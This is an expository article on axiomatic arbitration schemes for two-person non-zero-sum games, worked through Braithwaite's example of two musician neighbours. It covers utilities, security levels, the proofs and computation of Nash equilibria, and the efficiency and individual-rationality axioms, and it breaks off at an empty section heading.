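# Arbitrating two-person non-zero-sum games by stated axioms

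## Describing the dispute as a two-person game

An arbitration scheme is a rule for settling disputes between two parties whose interests partly conflict and partly agree. An arbiter applies it to a description of the dispute to get a single outcome. In wage talks between an employer and a union, or trade talks between two governments, some agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, but the sides differ over which of these to sign. Mathematicians began to study such rules around 1950 as part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. They wrote down as axioms the properties that a fair and efficient award should have, then worked out which rules satisfied them all.

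### Luke and Matthew

In a December 1954 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite presented an example small enough to compute by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to a problem of ethics. In the example, Luke and Matthew are bachelors in neighbouring flats with very poor soundproofing. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew improvises jazz on the trumpet. Both are free only between nine and ten in the evening, neither can move out, and neither has any legal means of silencing the other. What happens on one evening does not affect what either man wants on the next.

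Each man has two pure strategies, to play or to keep silent, so an evening has four possible outcomes. The table gives the payoffs, with Luke's number first in each pair.

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | (1, 2) | (7, 3) |
| Luke is silent | (4, 10) | (2, 1) |

Both men most prefer to play alone, and next to listen to the other play. Luke ranks silence third and both playing at once last, while Matthew ranks these two outcomes the other way around.

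### Deadlock and the arbiter

Suppose that each man plays every night in the hope that the other will give up. Luke then gets 1 and Matthew 2 each night. If Matthew stopped, Luke would get 7 and Matthew 3. If Luke stopped, Luke would get 4 and Matthew 10. Both men prefer either of these outcomes to both playing, but each does better if the other is the one who stops. So each has a reason to hold out, although both get less while neither stops.

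This problem differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a strategy that gives a better result whatever the other does, but both do badly when they use it. The prisoners would sign a binding contract at once if they could, but Luke and Matthew would first have to agree on its terms.

Threats make matters worse. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a game with dollar payoffs in which ordinary self-interested play gives player 1 nothing and player 2 $100. Player 1 can demand the whole $100 by threatening a move that would cost player 1 $1 and player 2 $200. Player 2 can refuse and threaten in return, and if both carry out their threats, player 1 loses $40 and player 2 loses $300. Luce and Raiffa declined to predict how such a quarrel would end, and they did not rule out the double loss.

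Luce and Raiffa argued that bargainers are often willing to let an impartial outsider settle their dispute. The arbiter wants to be fair and to be hired again, and so needs principles that can be defended to the loser. Applying these principles gives one outcome for each dispute, so Luce and Raiffa defined an arbitration scheme as a function that assigns exactly one pair of payoffs to every two-person game that is not strictly competitive.

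If Luke and Matthew chose among schemes by looking only at their own table, Luke would favour whichever scheme gave him the most nights and Matthew would favour the opposite, so they would still disagree. Because the function covers a whole class of games, they can instead judge the schemes over many possible disputes before they know which one they will have. This gives them a better chance of agreeing. Luce and Raiffa compared it to electing a judge when voters know the candidates' principles but not the cases.

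An arbiter has something to offer only when a dispute is not strictly competitive. In a strictly competitive game, the two parties rank all the outcomes, including random mixtures of them, in exactly opposite order. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves a very general form of an old folk theorem that in such games one party's payoff equals a negative multiple of the other's plus a constant. The payoffs can therefore be rescaled to sum to zero in every outcome. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both parties than another, so an arbiter could only take from one and give to the other. Luke and Matthew both prefer Luke's solo to the din, so their game cannot be rescaled into a zero-sum one.

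### How the idea arose

In an interview published in Fienberg's *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Raiffa described how he came to the subject as a graduate student at the University of Michigan. He was working on a project for the US Office of Naval Research and had been reading game theory because there was much interest in submarine warfare. In a 1950 report, he considered games that had no accepted solution, and imagined two friends bringing him one and asking "What's fair?" He began to find an answer during a lecture by William Haber, a labor arbitrator, and left partway through to write for hours.

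Raiffa followed the example of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had listed plausible conditions on any rule for turning individual preferences into a group preference and then proved that no rule could meet them all. Raiffa likewise listed the conditions he wanted an arbitration rule to meet and investigated what they jointly implied. The examiners excused him from his oral examination and accepted the report as his doctoral thesis, *Arbitration Schemes for Generalized Two-Person Games* (Raiffa, 1952). An article with the same title followed in 1953.

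John Nash had come to the same kind of problem from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much satisfaction each of two bargainers should expect from the chance to bargain, given that both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed of each other's tastes. The paper covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. This is true of two people bartering books and penknives, but not of Matthew and Luke, because Matthew can lower Luke's payoff from 7 to 1 by playing his trumpet. Nash took up the general case in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a RAND Corporation paper that appeared in a journal in 1953. It derives a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

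The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Arbitration scheme* credits Nash as the first to consider such a scheme, although he wrote about what rational bargainers would expect, not about arbiters. Luce and Raiffa thought that his solution could not be a prediction, because real bargainers often fail to agree, and they preferred to read it as an award that an arbiter could defend. Many writers treat "arbitration scheme" and "bargaining solution" as synonyms, but some distinguish them.

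### What the payoffs measure

The numbers in the table are utilities, which summarise a person's choices among gambles. Nash set out the assumptions behind them. A person can compare any two prospects, where a prospect may be a certainty (a new Buick tomorrow) or a lottery (a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac). These preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For that person, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Replacing a prospect in a lottery with an equally good one does not change how good the lottery is.

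From these assumptions it follows that one can attach a number u to every prospect so that better prospects get higher numbers and a lottery gets the average of its prizes:

u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

To obtain Luke's numbers, an arbiter fixes two of them arbitrarily, say 7 for playing alone and 1 for both men playing at once. The arbiter then describes a lottery in which Luke plays alone with probability p and both play with probability 1 − p, and asks which p would make it as good to him as hearing Matthew's solo for certain. Luke answers one half, so Matthew's solo scores ½·7 + ½·1 = 4. His answer for silence is one sixth, which gives 2. Matthew's scale runs from 1 for silence to 10 for his own solo. He values Luke's solo like a lottery with a 2/9 chance of his own solo and a 7/9 chance of silence, and both playing like one with a 1/9 chance of his own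 solo, so they score 3 and 2.

Because the arbiter picked the two end numbers freely, the zero and the unit of each scale carry no information. If u describes Luke's choices, so does au + b for any positive a. One could just as well write his four payoffs as 0, 1, ½ and 1/6.

These numbers represent only the choices used to construct them. Luce and Raiffa imagined someone who is indifferent between paying $9 for certain and an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. The utilities of paying $0, $9 and $10 are then 1, ½ and 0. The equal gaps reflect the person's dislike of gambling. The theory does not imply that going from a $10 loss to a $9 loss is as pleasant as going from a $9 loss to none, which would be an odd conclusion.

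The assumptions are open to doubt. Most people prefer a dollar to a cent and a cent to death, but some would keep the cent rather than accept any gamble between the dollar and death, however small the risk. Luce and Raiffa granted the point but replied that few applications include death among the outcomes. In his review of Braithwaite's printed lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes traced the lottery method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and pointed to experiments in which people's choices satisfied the axioms, at least in restricted situations (Suppes, 1958). Another philosopher had laughed at the bachelors and asked who had ever heard of such absurd computations. Suppes answered that how fast to drive on an icy road might make a decent textbook problem in mechanics, though nobody uses mechanics to decide it.

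### The payoff region

Luke can use a mixed strategy, in which he plays or stays silent according to a private chance device whose probabilities he sets. If both men toss their own coins each evening, the four outcomes come up equally often and the average payoffs are 3.5 and 4. That is a poor result, because on half the evenings both men play at once or neither plays.

If they can talk beforehand and make binding agreements, they can do better by tossing one shared coin to decide which of them plays alone. Luke's average payoff is then 5.5 and Matthew's is 6.5. Game theorists call such a coin toss a jointly randomized strategy. In general, the two men assign each of the four outcomes a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1, and each man gets the average of his own four payoffs weighted by those probabilities. The set of all payoff pairs they can reach this way is the payoff region.

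In a plot of the region, Luke's payoff is on the horizontal axis and Matthew's on the vertical. The din is the leftmost point, (1, 2), and silence is the lowest, (2, 1). Luke's solo is the rightmost, (7, 3), and Matthew's is the highest, (4, 10). The region is the four-sided figure with these points as its corners, including the interior. Its upper-right side is the straight line from (4, 10) to (7, 3).

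That side contains all the outcomes worth an arbiter's attention. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Any plan that leaves some probability on the din fails this test, because both men gain if they move that probability to Luke's solo. In the same way both gain if they move probability from silence to Matthew's solo. What remains is mixtures of the two solos. If t is the share of the nights on which Luke plays, the payoffs are

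(4 + 3t, 10 − 7t), with t between 0 and 1.

All the outcomes on this line are efficient. On the line, 7 times Luke's payoff plus 3 times Matthew's always equals 58. The same sum is 13 at the din and 17 at silence, so it never exceeds 58 anywhere in the region. An outcome that improved on a point of the line for one man without hurting the other would have a sum above 58.

Because the evenings are independent, the averages are the same whether t is the chance in a nightly lottery or a fixed share of the calendar. Luke and Matthew can cooperate to reach the line, but once they are on it, only t is left to dispute. Their interests are then strictly opposed, because each extra night for Luke is one fewer for Matthew.

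### What each can secure alone

Before accepting a given t, either man may ask what he could get without the other's help. His security level is the largest expected payoff that he can guarantee himself whatever the other does. Suppose that Luke plays with probability p. His expected payoff is

- p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p if Matthew plays, and
- 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p if Matthew is silent.

Luke can count only on the smaller of 4 − 3p and 2 + 5p. As p rises, the first falls and the second rises, so the smaller is largest when they are equal, at p = ¼. Both are then 3.25, which is Luke's security level.

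If Matthew plays with probability q, his expected payoff is 3 − q when Luke plays and 1 + 9q when Luke is silent. These are equal at q = 1/5, which gives Matthew a security level of 2.80. Calculating the two players' security levels requires the payoff table, because the drawing of the region alone does not determine them.

The Pareto efficient outcomes that give each party at least its security level form the negotiation set. For Luke and Matthew this is the entire line from (4, 10) to (7, 3). Luke gets at least 4 everywhere on it and Matthew at least 3, so the security levels exclude no value of t. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, stopped at the negotiation set because they held that the choice of a point within it depends on the bargainers' psychology and lies outside the mathematics. An arbitration scheme must also select a value of t. Braithwaite's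 award was 17/43, or about two nights in five for Luke.

This description assumes that each man receives the other's messages undistorted, that their agreements are binding, and that talking does not change what they want. Luce and Raiffa thought the last assumption was the hardest to accept. They also assumed that each man knows the other's utilities, and called that assumption extremely doubtful.

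### Three readings of the numbers

The description so far does not depend on comparing Luke's payoffs with Matthew's. Whether an arbiter may compare them depends on what the payoffs represent, and Luce and Raiffa distinguished three cases.

On the strictest reading, the payoffs are utilities that nobody can compare between the two men, and no payments change hands. It is then a mistake to argue that Matthew's solo is the better outcome because its payoffs add up to 14 and those of Luke's solo to only 10. Luke's unit is arbitrary, and multiplying his numbers by ten changes the totals to 50 and 73, which reverses the order.

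The payoffs may instead be utilities in a common unit, still without payments. An arbiter can then take into account that giving all the nights to Luke instead of Matthew raises Luke's utility by 3 and lowers Matthew's by 7. A common unit is hard to find, however. Luce and Raiffa compared the two parties to people who send each other measurements taken with differently marked rulers. They can meet and measure the same trouser leg, but there seems to be no object that two people can both measure in utility.

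On the remaining reading, the payoffs are money, each man's utility rises in proportion to the money, and either may pay the other. This changes the region of possible outcomes. Matthew should now play every night, because that outcome has the largest total, 14, and the two can divide the 14 as they like. If Matthew pays Luke 3, they end at (7, 7), which is as good for Luke as playing every night and more than twice what Matthew would get by listening. The efficient outcomes are now all the pairs that add up to 14, and the security levels do exclude some of them, since Luke's share can run only from 3.25 to 11.20. Braithwaite, however, asked only how the two men should divide their evenings, so Matthew can get Luke's silence on some nights only by letting him play on others.

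## Proving that the game has an equilibrium

Luke and Matthew can judge an award only against what will happen without one. If no arbiter steps in, each man chooses his own strategy and will change it if another would give him a higher payoff. The only patterns that can last are equilibria, pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. An equilibrium is therefore one candidate for the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. Many arbitration schemes measure each party's gains from that point.

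An arbitration scheme must give an answer for every dispute in its class, so a scheme that starts from what the parties would do if left alone would fail if some games had no equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, and he published a simpler proof in 1951. Both proofs show that a mapping has a fixed point, which is a point that the mapping sends to itself or that belongs to the set the mapping assigns to it. The same kind of argument proves that optimal threats exist.

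### Why the theorem needs mixed strategies

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. If the coins show the same face, player 1 wins a dollar from player 2. Otherwise player 2 wins a dollar from player 1. Whichever faces they choose, the loser would have done better to turn the coin over, so none of the four pairs of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If player 1 shows heads half the time, player 2 averages zero with either face and cannot gain by changing. The same holds with the players reversed, so a pair of fair coin tosses is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because if player 1 showed heads more than half the time, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then want to show tails too.

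Luke and Matthew's game has equilibria in pure strategies, but a theorem about all games must also cover matching pennies, which has none. Mixing lets each man choose any probability of playing, from 0 to 1. If Luke plays with probability p and Matthew with probability q, the pair (p, q) is a point in a square with sides of length 1, whose corners are the four pure outcomes. Unlike the corners alone, the square has no gaps, which the fixed-point theorems require.

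### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911 that if a set in a finite-dimensional space is closed, bounded and convex, any continuous mapping of the set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, and closed if it contains its boundary.

The theorem fails without these conditions:

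- Without continuity, a mapping can send every number from 0 up to ½ to 1, and every number from ½ to 1 to 0. No number stays put.
- A ring is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point of it.
- The numbers greater than 0 and at most 1 form a set that lacks one edge. Halving moves each of them towards the missing 0.
- The whole number line is unbounded, and adding 1 moves every point.

In one dimension the theorem is easy to see. The graph of a continuous mapping from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input. For a disc, Luce and Raiffa gave an informal argument. If a continuous mapping moved every point, each point could be sent to the rim along the ray that runs from its image through the point itself. This would push the disc continuously onto its rim while leaving every rim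 point in place, which is impossible without tearing the disc.

Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to mappings that assign to each point a set of points instead of a single point. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Each assigned set must be non-empty and convex, and the graph of the mapping must be closed. This means that if points P₁, P₂, … approach P, and points Q₁, Q₂, … taken from their assigned sets approach Q, then Q belongs to the set assigned to P.

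Matching pennies shows why convexity and a closed graph are needed. Let x be player 1's probability of showing heads. If x is above ½, player 2 should always show tails, and player 1's best reply to that is x = 0. If x is below ½, player 2 should always show heads, and player 1's best reply is x = 1. At exactly ½, player 2 is indifferent, so player 1's best reply can be any number from 0 to 1. This set contains ½, so ½ is a fixed point. If the set contained only 0 and 1, it would not be convex, and there would be no fixed point. If it contained only 0, the graph would not be closed, because every x just below ½ leads to 1 but ½ itself would not, and again there would be no fixed point.

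### The 1950 proof

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in only a few paragraphs that an equilibrium exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem as David Gale had suggested. Nash defined one set of strategies as countering another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of the mapping that assigns to each set of strategies all the sets that counter it.

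It remains to check Kakutani's conditions. For Luke the steps are as follows.

1. Luke always has a best reply. His expected payoff changes continuously with p, and p runs over a closed interval, so the payoff reaches a maximum somewhere.
2. The set of his best replies is convex. If two strategies both give him the most he can get against Matthew's q, any mixture of them gives the average of two equal numbers.
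3. The graph is closed. Suppose that a sequence of replies, each best against its own q, approaches a limit that is not best against the limiting q. Some other reply would then beat it by a definite margin. Because payoffs are continuous, that reply would already beat the replies near the end of the sequence, which contradicts their being best.

The same steps work for Matthew and for any finite number of players and strategies, so Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in every finite game.

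### Luke and Matthew's three equilibria

If Matthew plays with probability q, Luke gets 7 − 6q from playing and 2 + 2q from silence, so he should play if q is below 0.625 and keep silent if it is above. If Luke plays with probability p, Matthew gets 10 − 8p from playing and 1 + 2p from silence, so he should play if p is below 0.9 and keep silent if it is above. At the threshold itself, each may do either. Only three pairs (p, q) satisfy both rules: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.625).

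| Luke plays with probability | Matthew plays with probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (7, 3) |
| 0 | 1 | (4, 10) |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | (3.25, 2.80) |

Both men playing at once is not an equilibrium, because each would do better to stop while the other kept playing. Both staying silent is not an equilibrium either, because each would do better to start playing while the other stayed silent.

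In the mixed equilibrium, each man's probability of playing depends on the other man's payoffs. Luke plays on nine evenings in ten because only that frequency leaves Matthew indifferent between playing his trumpet and staying silent. The result is bad for both, because they play at the same time on 56% of the evenings and neither plays on another 4%.

The mixed equilibrium gives each man exactly his security level. At q = 0.625 Luke gets 3.25 whatever he does, and no other choice by Matthew would hold him to less. But Luke could guarantee himself an average of 3.25 by playing one evening in four. If he plays nine evenings in ten, as he does in the equilibrium, and Matthew plays every night, Luke averages only 1.3. No equilibrium can give a player less than his security level, because he could switch to the strategy that guarantees it.

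The choice among the three equilibria matters to an arbiter because the two solos are Pareto efficient. An arbiter who takes either solo as the disagreement point can only confirm it, since neither man can gain without the other losing. Both men can gain if the arbiter starts from the mixed equilibrium.

### The 1951 proof

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called the new proof "a considerable improvement". It uses Brouwer's theorem directly, so it relies on a mapping that sends each pair of strategies to a single new pair.

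The mapping compares each of a player's pure strategies with the player's current mixture, while the other player's mixture stays the same. The gain of a pure strategy is the amount by which it would beat the current average payoff, or zero if it would not beat it. Each probability then changes by the rule

new probability = (old probability + gain) ÷ (1 + sum of that player's gains).

Dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

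Suppose Luke and Matthew each start by playing half the time. Luke averages 3.5. Playing every evening would give him 4 and never playing would give him 3, so his gains are 0.5 and 0. His new probability of playing is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. Matthew averages 4. Playing every evening would give him 6 and never playing would give him 2, so his gains are 2 and 0. His new probability of playing is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 3 = 5/6.

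At an equilibrium, no pure strategy beats the current mixture, so all the gains are zero. The mapping therefore changes nothing, and every equilibrium is a fixed point.

Conversely, suppose that the mapping leaves a pair of strategies unchanged. At least one pure strategy that Luke uses has a payoff no higher than his average, because an average cannot be lower than every payoff that goes into it. That strategy has a gain of zero, so its new probability is its old one divided by 1 plus the sum of Luke's gains. Since the probability has not changed, the sum must be zero. None of his pure strategies therefore beats his current mixture, and no other mixture does either, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. The same holds for Matthew, so the pair is an equilibrium.

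The mapping is continuous because it uses only sums, products, the larger of two numbers, and division by a number that is never less than 1. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point.

Nash did not offer the mapping as a model of how people adjust, and applying it repeatedly is not a reliable way to find an equilibrium. A second round takes Luke's probability from 2/3 to 0.32 and Matthew's from 5/6 to 0.88, and further rounds bring them closer to Matthew's solo. In matching pennies, however, repeated rounds can move the players further from the equilibrium. If player 1 starts by showing heads 60% of the time and player 2 50% of the time, three rounds take them to 39% and 36%.

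### Checking the proof by computer

Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, wrote out the 1951 argument, including a proof of Brouwer's theorem, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Of the 4,768 lines, only 584 are about games, and more than half are a counting argument based on a theorem of the economist Herbert Scarf.

That argument shows where the fixed point comes from. A continuous mapping takes each division of 1 into a fixed number of shares to a division of the same kind. The shares add up to 1 before and after, so at least one share does not fall. Lyu and Li lay a fine grid over the divisions and colour each grid point according to a share that does not fall there. In Scarf's theorem, nearby grid points form "rooms" connected by "doors". An outside door opens into one room, and every other door connects two.

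We choose one colour and count the doors that lack only that colour. Exactly one is an outside door. A room that also lacks only that colour has exactly two such doors, and a fully coloured room has exactly one. The number of fully coloured rooms is therefore odd, so there is at least one. As the grid becomes finer, these rooms shrink towards a single point. At that point, none of the shares named by the room's colours falls, and every other share is zero. Since the total is fixed, no share can rise either, so the point stays where it is.

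Checking that a particular pair of strategies is an equilibrium takes much less work. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes how, for a competitive trading card game, an ordinary program proposes equilibria and Lean, the checking system that Lyu and Li used, verifies them in exact fractions. One can check Luke and Matthew's mixed equilibrium by hand. At these probabilities, Luke's expected payoff is 3.25 whether he plays or stays silent, and Matthew's is 2.80 either way.

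### More than one equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but gives no way to choose among several. This does not matter in strictly competitive games, because all equilibria give the same payoffs and strategies the players take from different equilibria still form an equilibrium. Nash pointed out in the 1950 paper that in other games, different equilibria can give different payoffs.

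The standard example is the battle of the sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other the ballet. The payoffs are (2, 1) if both go to the match, (1, 2) if both go to the ballet, and (−1, −1) if they go to different places. Going together to either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each chooses their own favourite event with probability 3/5 and has an average payoff of only 0.2. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they go to different places and each get −1.

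The deadlock between Luke and Matthew arises in the same way. Each man plays his strategy from the equilibrium he prefers, but the two strategies together are not an equilibrium.

Nash gave a similar example in 1951, with pure equilibria that pay (1, 2) and (2, 1), and remarked that in empirical tests players tended towards the first. This may be because player 1 has more to fear if both players hold out for their preferred equilibrium, since player 1 then loses 4 and player 2 loses only 1.

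Luce and Raiffa thought that this kind of fear could even lead players to an equilibrium that is worse for both. They described a game with one equilibrium with payoffs (12, 8) and another with payoffs (10, 6). To reach the better one, player 2 has to choose a strategy that loses 3,000 if player 1 does not cooperate. Player 1 may expect player 2 to avoid that risk, and then does best not to cooperate, which makes the risk real. Luce and Raiffa said they would hesitate to play for the better equilibrium themselves.

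### When the only equilibrium is bad for both

A game's only equilibrium can also be worse for both players than another outcome. Luce and Raiffa gave a version of the prisoner's dilemma in dollars. If both players cooperate, each wins $5. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector wins $6 and the cooperator loses $4. If both defect, each loses $3. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player would be $8 better off if both cooperated, but either could then gain another dollar by defecting. Luce and Raiffa expected intelligent players to defect if they played once and could not communicate, and they saw a role for government in changing the rules of such games.

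If the game is repeated 100 times, every equilibrium leads to defection on all 100 rounds. Both players defect on the last round because their choices can't affect later play. Since the last round is already settled, they also defect on the 99th, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Luce and Raiffa wrote that they would not play that way themselves, and expected most players to fall into unspoken cooperation for most of the game.

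Parties to a wage or trade dispute usually meet again, which weakens the case for using an equilibrium as the disagreement point. An arbiter who assumed that they would defect at every meeting would underestimate what they can achieve on their own. The arbiter could use security levels instead, but these are often low.

### Finding an equilibrium

When each player has two strategies, one can find every equilibrium by comparing straight lines, as above. Nash also solved a simplified poker game for three players by ruling out most strategies and solving equations for the rest. The game had a single equilibrium, which favoured the last player to act. Nash warned that the work grows quickly with the complexity of the game. If a contract has 20 clauses and a party can accept or reject each one, that party has about a million pure strategies.

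In 1964 Lemke and Howson published the method that is still standard for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. *Nash equilibria with partial monitoring; Computation and Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2013) gives a short account of it using labels, one for each pure strategy of either player. A pair of mixed strategies has a given label if the corresponding pure strategy is either unused or a best reply. In a pair that has all the labels, every strategy in use is a best reply, so the pair is an equilibrium.

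The search begins at an artificial point at which neither player uses any strategy, so that all the labels are present. For Luke and Matthew it runs like this:

1. Drop the label "Luke plays" by letting Luke play.
2. Matthew's best reply is silence. The label "Matthew is silent" is now present twice, because silence is both unused and a best reply.
3. Remove the duplicate by letting Matthew use silence.
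4. Luke's best reply to silence is to play, so the missing label returns. All four labels are present, and the search has found Luke's solo.

If the search starts by dropping the label "Luke is silent", it ends at Matthew's solo. None of the four possible starts leads to the mixed equilibrium, but restarting from Luke's solo and dropping "Luke is silent" does. Such restarts do not always work. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) contains a game with three equilibria, one of which no such path reaches.

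Each path has two ends, and one path begins at the artificial point. All the other ends are equilibria, so their number is odd. This holds for almost all two-player games, except those with certain ties between payoffs. Since an odd number cannot be zero, the method also proves, without Brouwer's theorem, that these games have an equilibrium. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) gives a textbook treatment and shows that each path has a direction. The two ends of a path therefore have opposite signs, which game theorists call their index. Luke's solo and Matthew's solo have index +1, and the mixed equilibrium has index −1.

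The index matters to an arbiter who wants to know where the parties would settle. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, cite a result that covers a broad class of ways players might adjust their strategies over time. If players who start near an isolated equilibrium always return to it, that equilibrium must have index +1. Under such a process, Luke and Matthew would not settle at the mixed equilibrium, even though it is the only one of the three that leaves them a gain to divide. The security levels give the same numbers and are a better reason for an arbiter to start from (3.25, 2.80).

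The Lemke–Howson method always finishes on games without such ties, but *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies. Computer scientists have strong evidence that every other exact method has the same trouble. The evidence concerns a class of problems called PPAD. Kontogiannis and colleagues explain that a problem in this class amounts to following arrows through a vast network in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a point where a line of arrows begins, the task is to find the end of a line or another beginning. An end must exist, but nobody knows a way to find it that is always much quicker than following the line.

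Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, credit the result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng. An arbiter who wants more than just any equilibrium faces a problem at least as hard. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for a class that contains PPAD. According to the overview in *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026), finding a second equilibrium given a first is NP-complete, as is finding one that uses particular strategies.

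These results concern worst cases. Equilibria of zero-sum games are easy to compute, and *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) gives a method that is fast on average for random games in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

### Approximate equilibria

An arbiter may accept a pair of strategies if neither party could gain much by changing its own. Researchers measure this gain after rescaling each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, neither party can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

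An early method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = ½. It starts with any strategy for Luke, finds Matthew's best reply to it, and then finds Luke's best reply to that. Luke tosses a fair coin to choose between his two strategies, and Matthew plays his reply. Luke uses a best reply half the time, so switching can gain him at most half the scale. Matthew's strategy is a best reply to one of Luke's two strategies, so he too can gain at most half.

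Later methods lowered the guarantee to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years, and then to one third. In October 2026 Li and Li lowered it to about 0.30954. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

There is probably a limit to such improvements. Rubinstein showed in 2016 that no method can achieve errors below some small constant in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size), assuming that problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that an older and slower method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is essentially the fastest possible for small errors, under the same assumption and another called PCP for PPAD. An OpenAI preprint reports a proof of PCP for PPAD. Other 2026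 preprints, by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude, report refutations of a related and better-known hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that these refutations do not directly contradict the assumption about PPAD, which already allows for savings as large as the reported ones.

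The best guarantee that any known polynomial-time method offers for all two-player games is 0.30954, which is weak for an arbiter. If Luke and Matthew each toss a coin every evening, Luke could gain 0.5 by changing his strategy, which is 0.08 of his scale from 1 to 7, and Matthew could gain 2, which is 0.22 of his scale from 1 to 10. Both gains are within the guarantee, yet the coin tosses give expected payoffs of (3.5, 4) and are not close to any of the three equilibria.

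## Writing fairness and efficiency as axioms

The arbiter still needs a scheme to set t, the share of nights on which Luke plays alone. Luce and Raiffa thought it impractical to invent schemes and try each on many disputes, since there are infinitely many of both. Axioms are quicker, because a short list can rule out infinitely many schemes at once.

Luce and Raiffa began with five loosely worded requirements:

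1. The award lies in the negotiation set.
2. It does not depend on the units in which the arbiter records utility.
3. It does not depend on the parties' names.
4. Similar disputes have similar awards.
5. The award reflects what each party could threaten to do.

They warned that these statements were rough, and that the one about threats most needed clarification. The standard axioms account for threats only through the disagreement point, so an arbiter has to settle that point with the threats in mind before applying the axioms.

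*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the usual notation. A dispute is a pair (S, d), where S is the payoff region and d = (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. A scheme F assigns to each dispute one point of S, with payoffs F₁ and F₂. The region is convex, closed and bounded, and contains at least one point that both parties prefer to d. The parties can give up payoff, so a point is also available if it gives each party no less than d and no more than some available point. If the disagreement point is Luke and Matthew's security levels, (3.25, 2.80), this adds a few small areas to their region. For example, Luke could give up 0.4 of the 4 he gets from Matthew's solo, which makes (3.6, 10) available.

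### Efficiency and individual rationality

Efficiency comes in two strengths:

- Weak: no point (y₁, y₂) of S has y₁ > F₁ and y₂ > F₂.
- Strong: no other point of S has y₁ ≥ F₁ and y₂ ≥ F₂.

In a plot of S, an award is strongly efficient if S contains no other point that is at least as high and at least as far right. Weak efficiency rules out only points that are both higher and farther right, so S may still contain points directly above the award or directly to its right. The point (3.6, 10) is weakly but not strongly efficient, because Matthew cannot get more than 10, but Matthew's solo gives him the same payoff and Luke a higher one. "Pareto efficient" without a qualifier means strongly efficient.

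Luce and Raiffa knew of no serious objection to efficiency as a standard for awards, but they doubted that it describes what bargainers do. Bargainers often move from the status quo in small steps and stop when no small change benefits both, even though a very different deal would help both. An arbiter who knows both parties' preferences can suggest that deal.

Individual rationality requires that F₁ ≥ d₁ and F₂ ≥ d₂, so neither player gets less than at the disagreement point d. This excludes the scheme that always picks the largest sum of payoffs. For Luke and Matthew, that scheme picks Matthew's solo, (4, 10), whatever the disagreement point is. If they started from (5, 3), arbitration would reduce Luke's payoff from 5 to 4. The same award is strongly efficient, so efficiency does not imply individual rationality. Nor does individual rationality imply efficiency, because staying at d is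 individually rational but forgoes all the gains. When d consists of the security levels, the two conditions together put the award in the negotiation set.

### Names and units

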